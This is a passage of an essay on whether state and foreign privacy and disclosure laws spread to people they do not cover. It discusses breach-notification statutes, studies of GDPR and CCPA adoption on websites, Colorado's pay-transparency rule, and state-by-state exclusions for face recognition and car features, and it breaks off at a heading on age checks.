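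Alaska's bill did not pass, even though some victims lived in the state. In April 2005, the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group with over 400 member companies, wrote to the committee chair asking him to limit notices to breaches that could cause harm and to remove individuals' right to sue. The group also favoured a national law that would replace the state ones. Alaska passed a notification law in 2008 through a different bill.

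Quantitative research on these laws has focused more on their effects than on why states passed them. Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) cites an estimate by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti that adoption reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The evidence that ChoicePoint caused the spread is the timing and statements such as the Alaskan one. This evidence is persuasive for 2005, when the number of states with a law rose from one to 23, but weaker for Alabama and South Dakota, which passed their laws 13 years later.

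States also changed California's law as they copied it. Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based, applied its law only to "information brokers", so a shop that lost its own customers' data did not have to notify them. Oklahoma's first law covered only state bodies. In Illinois, Representative John Fritchey said of the drafting, "We went beyond that, we've scaled back." Firms that followed California's rule everywhere would have given Georgians more protection than Georgia's own law did, but only for as long as those firms chose to follow it.

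### One breach under three laws

By 2014, the state laws differed widely, including in what data they covered and how quickly firms had to notify residents. Bisogni found that 25 states defined personal information more broadly than the common standard, and six covered paper as well as electronic records. Four states required firms to notify residents within 45 days. Hamilton counted 17 states with fixed limits by 2018, ranging from 30 to 90 days. Twelve of them had added the limit by amendment, so differences continued to appear after states had adopted the same basic rule.

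California, Connecticut and Wisconsin show what this meant in 2018:

| | California | Connecticut | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for notifying residents | No fixed number of days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Does a name with a fingerprint count as personal information? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the firm notify if harm is unlikely? | Yes | No | No, if there is no material risk of identity theft or fraud |

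Some of these rules have changed since. Connecticut shortened its limit to 60 days, and California introduced a 30-day limit in 2026.

Suppose a payroll company discovered on March 1, 2018, that an outsider had copied two files about workers in all three states. One file contained names and Social Security numbers. The other contained names and the fingerprints that workers used to clock in.

The company had to notify Californians about the Social Security file without unreasonable delay. It had until April 15 to notify people in Wisconsin and until May 30 to notify people in Connecticut, though both states also expected it to act sooner if it reasonably could. It had to send letters about the fingerprint file only to people in Wisconsin.

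Now suppose the company traced the outsider and found a security researcher who had deleted both files and never intended to misuse the data. The company could probably avoid notifying anyone in Connecticut or Wisconsin. It would still have to notify the Californians in the Social Security file, because California's law required notice based on the acquisition of the data, regardless of the risk.

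The company could also have used one strict procedure for everybody. It would treat fingerprints as personal information, ignore the harm exceptions, and send all the letters as soon as possible, by April 15 at the latest. On these three points, meeting the strictest rule also satisfies the others. The company would send extra letters about harmless incidents and cause some unnecessary alarm, but it would not have to compare the laws or risk misjudging an exception. Bingisser notes that no statute offers an objective test for whether criminals are likely to misuse the data, and that the deadline approaches while a company investigates.

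The contents of notification letters are harder to standardise. California requires a general description of what happened, but Massachusetts prohibits a notice to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. A firm with victims in both states therefore has to write at least two versions.

A firm may also have to notify state officials and consumer reporting agencies. In 2014, Bisogni counted 18 states that required notice to the attorney general and 30 that required notice to consumer reporting agencies. A letter to every customer does not satisfy these duties. Because the laws differ, the most practical arrangement may be one national policy on who receives a letter and when, with different wording and official reports for each state.

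### What firms are known to have done

There is little direct evidence on which approach firms choose. Bingisser says some organisations "overnotify", and cites testimony that the University of California, Los Angeles, decided to do so after a breach. Others notify too few people, either to avoid embarrassment or because they have not detected the breach. These examples don't show how common either practice is.

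Public archives of letters are a better source in principle. Bisogni collected 445 notifications from 2014 that attorneys general had published in California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, and identified letters that firms had sent in more than one of these states. He studied underreporting, missing dates and wording that plays down the danger. By then 47 states had laws, so even a complete archive would have shown little about voluntary notice. Only letters to people in Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota, the three states without laws, could have shown firms notifying people whom state law did not cover.

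Firms do not always notify people when a breach falls outside the legal definition. In August 2006, AOL published the search records of more than 650,000 subscribers without their names, and journalists identified one of them from her searches. Most state laws covered only data attached to a name, so they did not require AOL to notify the subscribers. Despite national publicity, AOL still had not notified them when Bingisser wrote about the case in 2008.

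Notification laws may protect people in other states more reliably through their effect on security than through the notices themselves, because a firm can notify Californians alone, but a safer database usually protects everyone in it. Schneier (2007), in *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, quotes a study based on interviews with seven information security officers, which concluded that having to notify the public leads organisations to adopt stronger security standards. Seven interviews are a small basis for a general claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

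ChoicePoint's later changes fit this pattern. It stopped accepting faxed business licences, began visiting new business customers before giving them access, and hid parts of Social Security numbers from many users. These measures protected people in every state. California's law was only partly responsible, since the company also reached a $15 million settlement in 2006 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Otto and colleagues say the settlement required virtually all the changes, but Smith had announced several of them to the House the year before, when the company was under pressure from the disclosure.

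### Why Congress did not replace the state laws

Feinstein reintroduced a national version of California's law in January 2005, a month before the ChoicePoint story broke. By the end of the year, members of Congress had drafted more than a dozen data security bills. Regan (2009) found that committees in both chambers had approved bills in later sessions, but that no general notification law had passed. Bisogni counts five more bills in the Senate alone in the two years before 2015, all of which failed.

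The failures are surprising because almost everyone claimed to want a national law. At the April 2005 hearing, the FTC, the FBI and both data brokers accepted the idea. The dispute was over whether the federal law would preempt (replace) state laws or only set a minimum that states could exceed. Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, asked for "a floor and not a ceiling". Feinstein disagreed, saying that different standards made notification difficult.

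Businesses wanted a single national rule. LexisNexis told the House that a federal law should let companies notify people quickly without having to sort through inconsistent state requirements. According to Bisogni, business groups argued that even a stricter national standard would be easier to follow than 47 separate ones. A national law could also have applied the same harm test everywhere. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, warned that consumers would "become numb" if firms told them about every breach.

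Consumer groups and state attorneys general feared that a federal law would take away protection people already had. President Obama's January 2015 proposal would have set a 30-day limit for notification and broadened the definition of personal information, but it would also have replaced every state law and barred private lawsuits, which 13 states allowed. It would have excused firms from notifying people when there was no reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm, although Californians were then entitled to notice in such cases. A bill from Representatives Burgess, Blackburn and Welch contained a similar harm test and would have displaced stronger state laws, according to *Choicepoint*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

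In July 2015 the National Association of Attorneys General urged Congress not to preempt state laws. It called state legislatures "laboratories of innovation" and defended the states' role in responding to breaches. In response to the complaint that strict state laws produced unnecessary notices, supporters argued that a firm that must disclose every breach has more reason to prevent one, and that it can follow a simple rule more easily than it can judge a thief's intentions.

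Compromise on a federal law was difficult because businesses mainly wanted it to preempt state laws, which was the other side's main objection. A federal minimum would have left businesses with all the state laws and one more rule to follow. Full preemption would have taken away powers that state attorneys general already used.

The spread of state laws probably made agreement on a federal law even harder. In 2005, a federal law modelled on California's would have given notification rights to people in 49 states who had none. Ten years later, it would have done so in only three states, while replacing the rights people had in the other 47. Federal proposals to displace state AI laws have since revived the dispute over preemption. Justia's 50-state survey, *Security Breach Notification Laws*, still lists a separate breach-notification statute for each state.

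## What measurements of websites show about privacy rights by location

Privacy rights on websites are easier to study than breach letters, which go to private addresses, because anyone can read a site's privacy policy or look for an opt-out link on its front page. Researchers can also visit the same site from several places and compare what it offers. The results of two such studies appear to conflict. In 2018, American online services that adopted new European privacy rights mostly limited them to Europeans. In 2023, most websites that showed California's opt-out link anywhere also showed it to visitors in Illinois, which had no comparable law.

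### Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

Frankenreiter used the start of the GDPR on May 25, 2018, to test the cost theory. The regulation does not apply when an American firm deals with an American customer. But if keeping two sets of privacy practices is expensive, American firms with European customers would be expected to make the same policy changes for their American customers as for their European ones.

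He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites roughly once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States, and 336 were leading sites in Germany and Britain. He studied policies because outsiders can rarely observe how a firm handles data. Policies also have some legal weight, since the FTC can act against a firm that violates its own. The privacy professionals he interviewed thought firms seldom departed from their policies.

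A computer program compared successive versions of each policy to measure how much text was new. American policies changed a good deal around the GDPR's start date, but less than European ones. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew from 3,405 to 3,973 words, or about 17%, while the average European one grew by about 60%. Google and Facebook replaced more than three-quarters of their text. Only 66 of the 357 American sites changed that much, and 133 added nothing.

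American and European sites differ in many other ways, so Frankenreiter also looked at 67 services that had a separate policy for each region. Of these, 33 added at least five percentage points more new text to the European policy than to the American one, and the average gap across all 67 was 13.7 points. Amazon rewrote its European policies three days before the GDPR took effect but did not change its American policy. WhatsApp added a long account of GDPR rights to its German site, while its American policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020.

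Counting the words added to a privacy policy can overstate the rights a firm gives its users. Pinterest's revised American policy was longer and listed the rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but it offered them only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU and three other countries).

### Rights for Europeans and rights for Americans

To find out who received which rights, coders read two versions of the privacy policy for each of 246 randomly chosen sites, one from April 2, 2018, and one from October 1. They checked each version against nine GDPR requirements. Seven were rights that consumers have against the firm, such as having their data erased, and two concerned the firm's legal basis for collecting data. The coders recorded whether the policy met each requirement, failed to meet it, or met it only for Europeans. Every American site therefore had two scores out of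 nine, one for its American customers and one for its European ones.

For example, Airbnb's April 2018 policy allowed any user to ask the company to erase their personal information, so it received the point for both groups. In January 2019 Airbnb changed the wording so that people could request full deletion only in "certain jurisdictions". Under the same coding rules, the new policy would receive the point only for Europeans.

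| October 2018 | EU sites, European customers | US sites, European customers | US sites, American customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of nine | 6.13 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Sites meeting more than half of the items | 73 of 96 | 52 of 150 | 10 of 150 |

The European sites had averaged only 1.57 in April, so the coding seems to pick up changes that the GDPR caused. American customers also gained a little, with protection improving on 44 of the 150 American sites and getting worse on 10.

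In October, 58 of the 150 American sites (39%) promised more to Europeans than to Americans. On this count, Frankenreiter's summary that most American services treat the two groups differently is accurate only for services that had strengthened their policies since April. The 92 sites that treated both groups alike usually promised little to either, and at most ten of them met more than half of the items.

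He then asked whether cost could explain why some firms extended the new rights to everyone. If so, small sites and sites with a large share of European visitors should have been more likely to treat everyone alike. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, he found no statistically significant link between the share of European visitors and treating everyone alike. Large sites were more likely than small ones to do so, the opposite of the prediction. In his model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of treating everyone alike, and one with 113 million had a 40% chance.

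A dating site the size of the smaller shop had an 81% chance. Its running costs are unlikely to differ much from a shop's, but its customers have more reason to worry about who sees their data. Frankenreiter therefore thinks customer demand matters, and suggests that large firms may also have hoped to discourage new American regulation. Seventy sites are too few to establish the motive, but they are evidence against the idea that firms extended the GDPR because they could not afford to separate their customers.

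### Firms that promised the same rights to everyone

Google and Facebook announced in spring 2018 that their new privacy terms would apply to users everywhere, and supporters of the cost theory cited this as proof. Facebook's conduct was less uniform than its announcement. It said it would use face recognition only for people who turned it on. According to a later federal complaint, Europeans did have to turn it on, but it came on automatically for many Americans. This allegation was part of the case Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion in 2019.

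Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Those users had much the same privacy terms as Europeans, but they could no longer rely on European regulators to enforce them. Some commentators thought this was the main purpose of the change.

Firms have made similar promises about California's law. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the CCPA's main rights to its customers throughout the United States. Such promises can be short-lived. Airbnb offered everyone the right to deletion but retreated nine months later.

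### California's opt-out link in five states

Tran, Frankenreiter and colleagues tested how far a California rule had spread within the United States. They visited 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023, using a VPN to appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Illinois and, from February, Utah. Virginia's privacy law was in force throughout the study, Colorado's took effect on July 1, and Utah's took effect at the end of the year.

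Their software looked for the words "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" or alternatives such as "Your Privacy Choices". It searched the page's code and the page as a visitor would see it, and the researchers checked screenshots when the two results differed. They tested the method by inspecting every site by hand for one day of the California visits. The software had reported two nonexistent links and missed two real ones.

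By the end of July, they had seen a link on 581 sites in at least one state:

| States where the link appeared at least once | Websites | Share of the 581 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 453 | 78% |
| California and Virginia only | 55 | 9.5% |
| California, Virginia and Colorado only | 25 | 4.3% |
| All except Illinois | 13 | 2.2% |
| California only | 9 | 1.5% |
| Other combinations | 26 | 4.5% |

The 453 sites in the first row went beyond their legal duties in Illinois and, at that time, in Utah, and arguably in Virginia and Colorado as well. Those last two states require firms to let people opt out but do not prescribe a link's wording, and most sites used California's wording there anyway. A link that satisfies California's detailed rule usually gives Virginians an adequate way to opt out too, so firms had little reason to design a second one.

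The sites that distinguished between states mostly followed the law. Eighty of them showed the link only in California and Virginia, or only in those two states and Colorado, the states with laws in force by July. In January, almost 100 fewer sites showed the link in Virginia than in California, but the gap had nearly closed by March. The number in Colorado rose sharply as its law's start date approached. These firms could evidently sort visitors by state, and they added each state when the law required it.

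The 78% figure leaves out the 435 sites where the researchers never saw a link. Many had no duty to show one, but some probably did. Judging by revenue and headquarters, the CCPA probably covered 496 of the sampled sites, and 147 of those showed no link in California. When the researchers read these firms' policies in November 2023, 43 said they did not sell personal information and 37 described another way to opt out. Another 41 mentioned neither the CCPA nor any right to opt out, so some firms apparently ignored California's rule even in California, although others extended it to Illinois.

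The rule also seems to have spread to firms it does not bind. Of 360 commercial sites whose owners had less than $25 million in revenue, 190 showed the link to Californians. Some of these firms may still fall under the CCPA for another reason, such as the number of Californians whose data they sell, but they do not publish that number.

All these results come from popular consumer sites. Tran and colleagues compare them with a study of 25,000 sites by Charatan and Birrell, in which they calculate that at most 15% offered any CCPA opt-out. That larger sample included foreign-language sites and sites not aimed at consumers, so it probably contained many that the law did not cover.

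### A link is not a right

In July 2023, visitors in Illinois could find a link called "Your Privacy Choices" on Walmart's website. Those who clicked it and selected Illinois as their home state read that "additional requests are not available in your state of residence". Walmart added that it was campaigning for a national law with one approach for all states. A scan for links would count Walmart as having extended California's rule to Illinois, although Illinois residents got the link without the additional requests.

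Lumen, a telecommunications company, let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data and let Virginians opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, roughly matching each state's law. The researchers checked what the links led to on only some sites, so they could not say how many others resembled Walmart or Lumen. The figure of 453 is best read as an upper limit on the number of sites that gave visitors in all five states a working opt-out through the link.

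Whether companies give all Americans the privacy rights that Californians have matters for federal policy. At the end of 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, blocked a national privacy bill that a committee had approved by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have replaced stronger state laws, and California's governor and privacy regulators opposed it. Tran and colleagues argue that Pelosi was almost certainly right if companies give everyone those rights. If they do not, she may have protected Californians at the expense of other Americans. Tran and colleagues lean towards the first view, but a count of links cannot support it without evidence that people in Illinois can use the links.

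### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the difference comes from the places being compared. Amazon already ran separate sites for the United States, Britain and Germany, so writing a different policy for Europe took little extra work. Few companies have a separate site for Illinois, and hiding the link there would also hide it from visiting Californians.

The studies also measured different things. Frankenreiter counted the rights a policy promised to each group, while the 2023 study counted a visible link. If Frankenreiter's coders had read Walmart's page, they would have recorded a right limited to certain places. With no change in its practices, Walmart would therefore count as evidence of uniform adoption in the 2023 study and of differentiation in Frankenreiter's.

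Cost probably also explains some of the differences between the results. Showing a link to one more visitor costs almost nothing, so a firm saves little by hiding it. Granting rights of access and deletion is more expensive, because someone has to verify who is asking, find the data and provide or delete it. An opt-out that works also reduces the firm's advertising income. Walmart's arrangement fits this explanation, since it treated people differently only where treating them alike was more expensive.

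The studies' dates also matter. At the time of the first study, the GDPR had just taken effect and hardly any Americans had comparable rights at home. By 2023, California's law was three years old and other states were passing similar laws. A company designing a privacy page that year could expect to need it in several more states soon, which made a single national version more attractive.

### Trackers on websites outside Europe

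Some privacy measures are harder to limit to one group of customers than a right to request deletion. Websites often load code from outside advertising or analytics companies, and this code can track people from site to site. If the owner removes one company's code from the site, visitors everywhere may benefit. Frankenreiter acknowledges that a study of policy texts, like his, would miss this change.

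In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues looked for this effect on more than 110,000 websites between May 2017 and November 2018. After the GDPR took effect, sites with European audiences contacted 8.1% fewer domains belonging to outside companies, and other sites contacted 2.4% fewer. The number of these domains that placed cookies, the small files used to recognise a returning browser, fell by 12.8% on sites with European audiences and by 5.5% on other sites.

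The reduction in contacts disappeared within four months on sites with non-European audiences. The fall in outside companies' cookies looked more durable. Some of the non-European sites may also have had a legal reason to change. The researchers classified audiences mainly by the country ending of a site's address, and a firm whose site has a non-European ending can still sell to people in Europe.

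Peukert and colleagues' main data came from servers in California, so they could not see whether a site behaved differently for a European visitor. They checked this on 775 sites using records from real users in the EU and the United States. The sites' contacts with outside companies fell by 16.7% for EU users and 16.6% for US users. These similar declines suggest that the owners changed the sites for visitors in both regions, although the check had only one month of data from before the GDPR. The study is the best evidence here that a foreign rule changed what firms did for people it did not protect, but the change outside Europe was small and partly temporary.

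### Measurements from 2024 onwards

More recent data show much larger differences by location. Yu and colleagues (2026) visited popular websites from ten countries in January 2025 and recorded connections to trackers for 60 seconds per site. On the 420 sites that loaded in every country, visits from Germany and Spain averaged 4.8 tracker connections, about half the 9.7 average for visits from the other eight countries. Visits from California, the only American location in the study, averaged 11.7.

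Cookie banners had spread further than the reduction in tracking. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries and 97 showed none anywhere. The other 204 showed one in some countries but not others, including 68 that showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe. As with Walmart's link and its answer, firms extended the visible notice more readily than the costly protection.

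The effect of ignoring a banner can depend on the visitor's location. On a sample of 36 sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California. European law generally requires a site to wait for consent, while California lets it track people until they object. An American who ignores a European-looking banner may therefore have little protection, even without having agreed to anything.

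Enforcement probably matters as well as the text of the law. Brazil, India and South Korea also require consent before tracking, yet far fewer of the 420 sites showed banners there than in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues rate enforcement as low in Brazil and India and medium in South Korea. This is only a correlation, but it fits the expectation that firms will not adjust to a rule they can ignore without penalty.

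Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone, in *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, visited 535 news, shopping and government websites from locations in the EU, Britain, Canada and California. Their paper cites an October 2024 court decision, so it is more recent than the five-state study. They counted a site as varying by location if it opened in only some of these places, or showed a consent banner or "Do Not Sell" link in only some. By that test, 25.8% of the sites varied, including 45.1% of American sites and 10.7% of EU sites.

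The American figure is close to that of the ten-country study, in which 49% of the popular global sites varied their banners. The overall figure is lower because the sample includes many government sites and European sites that mainly serve people in their own countries. A German ministry, for example, has little reason to design a page for Californians. The test also misses subtler differences, such as when two banners look alike but offer different choices.

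Smeets and colleagues checked both whether the sites varied by location and whether they obeyed the law. Of 535 sites, 523 broke at least one requirement the researchers had drawn from EU law, and 312 of the 315 sites they judged subject to the CCPA broke at least one of its requirements. Many of these breaches may have been minor, since the lists contained 25 requirements for EU law and 14 for the CCPA. But a site that looks the same everywhere may be breaking the same rule everywhere, so a uniform page alone does not show that a firm has adopted the strictest rule.

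### Opt-out signals from browsers

People who use opt-out links have to opt out one site at a time. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that automatically sends an opt-out request to every site a person visits. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026) notes that most of the new state privacy laws require firms to honour universal opt-out signals. Yu and colleagues list California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon as states that recognise GPC specifically.

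Texas law is unusual in requiring a firm to support an opt-out technology for Texans only if the firm already uses that technology to comply with a similar law in another state. A company that honours GPC for Californians may therefore have to honour it for Texans too, at little extra cost.

GPC also makes it harder for a firm to separate its customers by home state, because the signal does not include that information. The firm must either determine the user's state another way or honor the signal from everyone. On the cost theory, firms should therefore honor GPC even for users outside the states that require it, at least if they earn little from selling data.

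The available counts do not yet test that prediction. In July 2023, Tran and colleagues found that 239 of 911 sites honoured GPC, based on statements on their pages, but they visited the sites only from California. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found 64 American bank websites that honoured GPC. The study's crawler could not reach 234 sites, so the researchers visited those by hand through a Californian connection. On six sites, a message confirmed the opt-out even though the testing tool had detected no support for it. To compare states, researchers would need to visit the same sites with GPC switched on from California and from another state, such as Illinois.

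### What scans from outside a firm cannot see

A firm may check where a customer lives only after the front page has loaded, so a scan of that page alone would miss the check. Walmart asked visitors to choose their state of residence, and a shop with customer accounts could look up a delivery address instead.

An outsider also cannot follow data once it has left the browser. Yu and colleagues point out that if a browser never connects to a tracker, it is certain to have sent the tracker no data, but a connection does not show what the recipient did next. The recipient might delete the data because the site has attached an opt-out notice. It might also be a "service provider", which works for the site under a contract that forbids it to use the data for its own business. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains that the CCPA allows sites to keep sending data to such companies after a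 person has opted out. The same traffic could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on a contract that the researcher cannot read.

Asking firms for their records gives a closer view of their internal practices. Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons in VCR Repair*, used 109 popular Android apps under invented names, recorded what data the apps sent, and then used the CCPA to request the information each developer held. Sixty-nine developers gave a substantive reply, and all but one of those replies included actual data. But the replies omitted identifiers, such as a device's number, that 55 of the 69 apps had collected, and location data that 21 had collected.

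These failures affected people whom the law protects, and the apps' privacy policies mentioned the CCPA. A scan of those policies would have found the right but missed the incomplete answers. The testers were all Californians, and they simply stated that they lived there when they sent requests by email or through customer support. The study therefore does not show how the same developers would have answered someone from Illinois. Tran and colleagues planned to make that comparison for websites by submitting opt-out requests on behalf of people in both states.

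## When firms avoid a state's residents: job advertisements, cars, face recognition and age checks

A website loses little by showing an opt-out link, so it has no reason to turn visitors away. Other duties have led firms to exclude a state's residents altogether. The best-measured case is Colorado's rule on stating pay in job advertisements, because there are counts of employers that complied and of those that tried to avoid the rule by refusing to hire Coloradans.

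### Pay in Colorado's job advertisements

Colorado's Equal Pay for Equal Work Act, which took effect on January 1, 2021, was the first American law to require employers to state the pay or pay range in every job advertisement. It applies to any employer with at least one worker in the state.

Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, measured the effect of Colorado's law using job advertisements that the data company Lightcast had collected from more than 45,000 websites. In 2020, about 35% of Colorado's advertisements stated pay. The share rose to about 50% as soon as the law took effect and to nearly 70% over the following year. In other states, the share moved between 30% and 40% with no clear trend.

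The flat trend outside Colorado is evidence against many employers having started to state pay everywhere, at least in the first year. Colorado accounted for only about 3% of the advertisements in the 2020 data, but large employers advertise in many states, so the share stating pay elsewhere would have risen if most of them had done this. Some may have done so without moving the average, since most employers in the data did not advertise in Colorado. Most jobs were also easy to treat differently by state, because an employer with shops in Denver and Phoenix already advertises their jobs separately and can state pay only in the Denver advertisement.

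Many employers did not fully comply even in Colorado. Those with at least 100 advertisements often stated pay for some jobs but not others. In the best-paid tenth of occupations, fewer than half of the advertisements stated pay in 2021, compared with about 65% in the worst-paid tenth. Arnold and colleagues infer that employers have more to lose by revealing pay for senior jobs, where they prefer to bargain. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Notice Regarding Labor Law Compliance* (2021) pointed out that stating pay could take as little as two numbers and four words.

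### Remote jobs closed to Coloradans

A single advertisement for a remote job can reach the whole country, so an employer cannot easily show the pay only to Coloradans. Some employers kept the pay private by refusing to hire Coloradans. The Colorado Sun found that Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, had advertised an engineering job open to people anywhere in the United States "with the exception of Colorado". The property company CBRE and the scooter company Lime used similar wording. CBRE had offices in the state, and Lime had just won a five-year contract with Denver.

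The state's first guidance had made this look lawful. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, explained in July 2021 that the rules exempted jobs "to be performed entirely outside Colorado". Some employers concluded that the exemption covered remote jobs closed to Coloradans.

Aaron Batilo, a software engineer near Denver, set up a website where people could report these advertisements. By late June 2021 it listed 193 advertisements from 98 companies, including Airbnb, Nike, Hilton and IBM. By November it had named more than 160 employers, according to Money (2021). A television newsroom's own search, which WKYC published, found 10.

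The state's estimate suggested a much smaller problem. Its labor department sampled hundreds of remote job advertisements from Colorado-based and national employers and found that under 1% excluded Coloradans. It also identified dozens of employers that excluded them, using complaints, tips and its own research.

These figures are compatible, because Batilo counted the employers that excluded Coloradans but not the advertisements that remained open to them. The state's job board alone carried more than 30,000 remote jobs that June. Batilo's 193 advertisements would be about 0.6% of those, although the two lists did not cover the same jobs. The state's estimate is imprecise, because 1% of a few hundred advertisements is only a few, and the department had an interest in showing that the law worked. But the estimate is still better evidence of how common exclusion was than a list of well-known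 companies.

### How Colorado responded

On July 21, 2021, the department changed its guidance and wrote to employers whose remote job advertisements left out pay and excluded Coloradans. It told them that an employer with any staff in Colorado must state pay for a remote job that can be done from anywhere, even if the advertisement excludes Coloradans. Only jobs tied to a workplace in another state are exempt. In the department's view, excluding Coloradans expresses "a preference among applicants" and does not change where the work can be done.

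The duty therefore depends on where the employer has staff and where the work can be done, not on where the applicant lives. Suppose an Ohio retailer has 2,000 employees, one of whom works from her house in Boulder, Colorado. The retailer must state the pay when it advertises for a remote accountant, even if it intends to hire someone in Ohio. If the Boulder employee leaves and the retailer hires nobody else in Colorado, the duty ends.

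This removed most of the benefit of excluding Colorado applicants. If the law had protected only applicants who live in Colorado, an employer could have escaped it by turning them away. Under the revised guidance, an employer can escape it only by having no Colorado staff. The guidance also benefited people in other states, whether or not employers wanted to help them, because anyone who reads a remote advertisement can see the pay.

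Money reported that by November 2021, 84% of the employers the department had contacted had replied, and many had set a date for adding pay. Hilton and IBM, both of which had been on Batilo's list, were now stating pay in some advertisements. Nike, Hallmark and Marsh & McLennan still excluded Coloradans from some remote jobs.

Some other employers advertised the same remote job twice, stating the pay only in the version for Coloradans. Under the department's interpretation, the version that omitted the pay broke the law. The financial company Chime used a single advertisement but labelled the salary as applying to "Colorado-based roles", so readers elsewhere could see the figure but Chime had not promised to pay it to them.

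SHRM's article noted that the guidance was the department's official opinion, not binding law. The department has relied more on persuasion than punishment. It can fine an employer between $500 and $10,000 per violation, but Arnold and colleagues report that it had collected only $238,000 by October 2024, after 1,747 complaints.

### Whether Colorado lost jobs

Arnold and colleagues found no fall in the number of job advertisements or in employment in Colorado after the law took effect. They compared each employer's advertisements for the same occupation in the same county over time. The average was 0.4 advertisements a month, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than 0.025, or about 6%.

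HR Dive reported a less favourable estimate from Recruitonomics, a research site run by the recruitment company Appcast, that job advertisements on Indeed fell by 8.2% more in Colorado than in Utah. This comparison is weaker because it uses one neighbouring state, whose job market could have differed from Colorado's for other reasons. Arnold and colleagues compared Colorado with all the other states and controlled for changes within each occupation.

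Neither estimate measures remote jobs separately. Arnold and colleagues dropped advertisements that had no county, so a job open to people anywhere may be missing from their data or appear under the employer's address. Some Coloradans could have lost access to remote jobs without any change in these totals.

### What changed as other states followed

Arnold and colleagues count ten more states and five local governments that had passed similar laws by March 2025. The ABA Journal's *State laws about pay transparency in job ads are gaining popularity* puts the number of states at 15 or more. The counts probably differ because some states require employers to reveal pay only at a later stage or on request.

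Each new law made it less practical to exclude a state's residents. Colorado, California, Washington and New York City together account for about 20% of American job advertisements, according to the New York Fed's *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025). An employer that could manage without applicants from Colorado would find it much harder to avoid all four places. Guidance in Bloomberg Law is to write every advertisement to the strictest state's standard, because excluding states leaves employers with fewer candidates. A lawyer quoted by the Toledo Blade (2024) said that following the strictest state's law is sometimes easiest for large employers.

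National data are consistent with this advice but do not show how many employers took it. In states without a pay law, the New York Fed found that the share of advertisements stating pay rose by 27 percentage points between January 2020 and March 2025. Since Arnold and colleagues saw little change there through 2021, most of the increase must have come later, as more states passed laws. National employers that now use one advertisement everywhere could explain part of the increase. But some large job sites also began adding their own salary estimates, and the Toledo Blade reported that younger workers increasingly expect to see pay, and the data do not separate these causes.

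### Two Massachusetts laws on car repair

Carmakers responded in opposite ways to two Massachusetts repair laws. The first, passed in 2012, required them to sell owners and independent garages the same diagnostic and repair information that their dealers received. In January 2014, the main carmakers' associations agreed with groups representing repairers and parts sellers to follow the Massachusetts rule nationwide. In return, those groups agreed to stop campaigning for more state laws.

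This was uniform adoption, but the carmakers agreed to it partly to keep other states from passing their own repair laws, which could have differed from state to state. The duty was also hard to confine to Massachusetts, because a garage in Rhode Island could use a manual or diagnostic tool bought in Boston.

In November 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a second law, covering the data that cars send wirelessly to their makers. From the 2022 model year, any car sold in the state with such a system had to have a standard platform that gave owners and their chosen garages access to the data. A car that did not use the wireless system did not need the platform. An industry association sued to block the law. Subaru and then Kia turned off connected services in new cars for Massachusetts residents, who lost features such as starting the engine from a phone.

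The difference fits the cost theory. Carmakers already had the repair information that the first law made them share. The second law required a new platform with a large fixed cost, while a company could switch off a connected service for one state's customers through their subscriptions. Subaru and Kia kept selling cars in Massachusetts and withheld only a feature from residents.

### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

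Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Texas has a similar law with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

Firms spend little to ask for consent on a screen, so their main financial burden is the risk of damages if they get it wrong. If an app scanned 100,000 people in Illinois without valid consent, damages at the lower rate could reach $100 million. A free app or a minor feature may not earn enough to justify that risk.

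Several companies have kept face recognition products or features out of particular states. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois. In 2018, Google let users of its Arts & Culture app match their selfies with museum portraits, but not in Illinois or Texas. When Amazon's Ring added face recognition to its doorbell cameras in late 2025, it left out both states and Portland, Oregon. Consent is particularly hard to get for a doorbell camera, because the owner can agree to the scan but a passing stranger has not.

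Exclusion can also be temporary. In May 2022, three months after Texas sued Meta over face recognition, the company turned off some Facebook and Instagram filters in Texas and Illinois. It later restored them in Texas for people who opted in. This was differentiation, because users in most other states did not have to opt in.

After agreeing to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over its photo-tagging system, Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down worldwide. The company cited wider concerns about face recognition, so the lawsuit may have been only part of the reason. The shutdown ended this use of people's faces outside Illinois too, but it did not give people there a legal right to refuse consent in future.

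### Websites that block states with age checks

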